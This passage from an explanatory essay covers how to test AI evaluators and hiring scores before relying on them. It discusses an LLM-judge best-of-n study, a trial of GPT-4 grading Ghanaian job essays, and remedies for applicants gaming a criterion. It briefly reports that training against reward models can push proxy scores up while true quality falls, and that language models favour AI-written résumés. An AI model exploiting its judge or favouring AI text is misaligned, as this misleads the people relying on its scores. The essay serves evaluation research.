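Neither essay shows how well anyone does the job, so the firm should also track how closely grades match job ratings over several years. As in the EVA study, these records need a comparison group. A firm with many offices could randomly choose some to use the grade and have the others collect it without using it. Applicants would have to know whether the office they were applying to used the grade, or they would all prepare the same way. Offices that use the grade will also employ few low scorers, so the firm should compare people within the same range of grades. These records are the best evidence on the true goal, but the firm will have been hiring analysts for several years before it has them.

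### A trial run of the intended use

AI developers can test an evaluator in its intended use before anything depends on its scores. Landesberg (2026) did this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* for *best-of-n selection*, in which a model writes n answers to the same prompt, a judge scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each from Meta's Llama models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Reference scores that came with the data stood in for true quality. Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement the judge achieved:

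recovery = (quality of judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of best answers − quality of random choices).

Each term is an average over all the prompts. A judge no better than chance recovers 0%, and a perfect one recovers 100%.

GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, and Landesberg says development teams often regard about 0.5 as good enough. But recovery was only 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

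Most of the 0.47 has nothing to do with choosing between answers. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor answers from all of them. These differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. The judge was fairly good at telling which prompts had gone well, but best-of-n selection never compares answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Landesberg's figures imply that the overall correlation breaks down as follows:

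0.53 × √(0.81 × 0.74) + 0.27 × √(0.19 × 0.26) = 0.41 + 0.06.

Here 0.53 is the implied correlation between the average scores for each prompt. Judging between answers to the same prompt contributes only 0.06 of the 0.47. An employer would make a similar mistake by checking a test's accuracy on applicants for every job from receptionist to partner, then using the test to choose between analysts.

Ties made matters worse, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. In 67% of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, it gave both the same score. When the top answers tie, the system has to pick one at random.

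Landesberg also tried five judges on a smaller set of about 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

If scores and quality were jointly normal, recovery would equal their correlation within prompts, and the two are close for all five judges. A developer planning to use best-of-n selection should therefore ask for the correlation within prompts or for recovery itself.

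The overall correlation is also easy to inflate. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart. Rescaling the five judges' scores to match the reference scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because rescaling kept the answers in the same order.

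Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% on 7,000 pairs, though 500 of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer. But when two judges compared all four answers in pairs, on 40 and 100 prompts, both did worse than when they scored each answer separately.

A pilot showed a sharper contrast, with an overall correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 2.2%. It isn't directly comparable with the main result because it had only 24 prompts and all the answers came from one model, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 supplying the reference scores. The correlation within prompts was 0.29, which would normally go with a recovery of nearly 30%, so the 2.2% is probably partly bad luck. The pilot shows that a high overall correlation can occur alongside poor choices, but not that it makes them more likely.

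A rehearsal doesn't need a reference score for every prompt. With reference scores for a random 10% of prompts, Landesberg estimated recovery at 23.2% (17.3% to 29.1%), close to the result with all prompts scored. Concentrating on prompts where the judge's top two scores were closest gave less precise estimates than choosing prompts at random.

All of this is selection, because the models had written their answers before the judge scored them and learned nothing from its verdicts. Training a model against the judge would add adaptation, which Landesberg leaves out of the study. A trial meant to predict the effects of training has to include some training, with correct answers that the judge can't see. Even then, a short run can be falsely reassuring. In OpenAI's experiments with reward models, the gold score rose before it fell, and Zhou's repeated runs with the same setup gave different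 results.

### GPT-4 as a grader of job applications

*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports a trial that comes close to a pilot with real stakes. A Ghanaian non-profit hires graduates to teach in poor rural schools for two years. Applicants answer six essay questions, each marked from 1 to 5, and those who score at least 18 points in total can attend a day of in-person tests, including a mock lesson and an interview.

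In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to three groups. In one, human graders decided alone. In another, GPT-4 decided alone, using the organisation's marking scheme. In the third, human graders gave a grade, then saw GPT-4's and could revise their own. Different people ran the in-person tests, without knowing which group an applicant had been in.

| | Human graders | Human graders with GPT-4's advice | GPT-4 alone |
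|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 194 | 328 | 175 |
| Reached the pass mark | 59% | 66% | 93% |
| Attended the in-person tests | 28% | 33% | 48% |
| Received an offer | 21% | 25% | 39% |
| Offers among those who attended | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| Correlation of essay and in-person grades | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Advice from GPT-4 made little difference, partly because graders who disagreed with it still gave a different grade 81% of the time. When GPT-4 graded alone, nearly twice as many applicants received offers, but much of this was because it passed 93% of them. If the human graders had passed as many, and the extra applicants had attended and succeeded as often as the others, about 32% would have received offers, which accounts for roughly 12 of the 18 percentage points between the two groups. The difference in offers among those who attended could be due to chance.

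Comparing equal numbers of top scorers is fairer. Among roughly the top 50 in each group, about 32% received offers under human grading and 49% under GPT-4. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 ranked applicants better than the human graders did.

The correlations support the same conclusion but are less reliable. They come from about 55 people in the human group and 84 in the GPT-4 group. The human graders had also rejected more of their low scorers, which tends to lower the correlation among the rest. When Awuah and colleagues used both sets of grades to predict in-person results for all 247 people who attended, GPT-4's grades had more weight in the prediction, but the difference could be due to chance. The in-person tests are only a proxy for how well someone teaches.

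Applicants had little opportunity to adapt to GPT-4 because they never saw the marking scheme and didn't know who or what would grade them. *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence* (AEA RCT Registry, 2023), the public plan for the trial, lists a start date of 5 July 2023 and was published on 10 July. Recruitment normally runs from March to July, so few applicants could have read the plan in time.

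Applicants had adapted to the essays, though. A detection program classified 45% of the answers as written by a language model, and 60% of applicants had submitted at least one such answer. On average, GPT-4 scored these answers 0.48 points higher than the others, and human graders scored them 0.30 points higher. Over six answers, the GPT-4 difference adds up to nearly three points, which is a lot when the pass mark is 18. Some of the difference may reflect which applicants chose to use a language model. In the human-graded group, applicants whose essays came entirely from a language model received offers about as often as the rest (20% versus 21%).

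The trial therefore measured accuracy under stakes for the essays, but closer to static accuracy for GPT-4 as their grader. To find out how well GPT-4 would grade once applicants knew it was grading their essays, the organisation would have to announce its use and repeat the comparison in later years.

Applicants might then choose a writing tool to suit the grader. The website The State of AI describes a preprint by Xu, Li and Jiang in which eight of nine language models favored AI-written over human-written text when screening résumés. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were up to 60% more likely to be shortlisted.

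### Remedies and their costs

If accuracy would fall too far, the user can offer a weaker reward. In the essay example, gaming with a variance of 1 lowered the correlation from 0.89 to 0.67. If halving the reward halves what each applicant adds to their score by gaming, the variance falls to 0.25 and the correlation recovers to 0.82. But a weaker reward also encourages less useful work, which would have been a loss in the Indian schools. An employer can't halve the reward when it is a job, so the practical option is to make the essay count for less.

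Frankel and Kartik make a similar recommendation, which is to give less weight to data that people can manipulate than current records seem to justify. With several measures, this applies most to those that are easiest to change. For example, a lender might rely less on how much of their credit borrowers are using and more on the length of their credit history, if the length is harder to change.

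Moving from the stable weight to the optimal one can improve accuracy only slightly. In the scholarship example, it reduces the mean squared error by about 9%, or by about 7% if gaming ability varies three times as much. The gain can be much larger when the weakest candidates do most of the gaming. Frankel and Kartik construct an extreme case in which the stable rule is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the optimal rule makes almost no errors.

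The user also has to resist refitting the weight to the latest data, which would give a higher weight only because the low one discourages gaming. The advice to give the score less than the stable weight can reverse if the ability to raise a score is useful in itself, as it may be to a college. With the scholarship example's figures, the college should give the score more than the stable weight if gaming ability makes up more than 38% of what it wants.

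Adding measures to the criterion can make improvement more attractive than gaming, as when the consulting firm added an interview to its essay. But each extra measure costs money and helps only if it is hard enough to game.

Randomising the criterion can take fewer resources. In the earlier example of a state maths test that always covered the same four of ten topics, pupils scored 80 but averaged only 56 across all ten. If the state drew four topics at random each year, these pupils would score 56 on average, but the choice of topics would typically move their score in any one year about eight points up or down. The state could remove most of this variation from a school's average by giving each pupil a different random set of topics.

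Some researchers would also randomise the decisions themselves. Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg (2019), who argue that this can improve accuracy and reduce the resources people put into manipulation. Applicants who lose a place in a random draw may find the result hard to accept.

Secrecy takes little effort and worked fairly well in the Kenyan phone study. Some American employers may already be benefiting from it. Sparks (2026), in *AI Is Changing Teacher Hiring. Here’s How*, reports that school districts increasingly use AI in hiring and that most teachers looking for jobs don't know this.

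But if the criterion is secret, people can't deliberately improve on it, and they may adapt to one they have imagined. If only a few applicants find out the rule, a very selective employer may be worse off than if everyone had known it. Disclosure laws also limit how much an organisation can hide. Secrecy offers little protection when a language model can guess what a good answer looks like, as the Ghanaian essays suggest.

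Replacing the criterion regularly gives people less time to learn how to game it. But it also makes results from different years harder to compare and discourages slow preparation that might have led to real improvement. In the American job-training programme, managers learned to game one set of measures after another.

Each replacement also needs checking before use. The consulting firm could add next year's essay question to this year's test without counting it. If applicants can't tell which question counts, they should try equally hard on both, so the firm gets answers from people with a job at stake. It would still have to wait for job ratings, and it would learn only how accurate the question is in its first year, before anyone could prepare for it.
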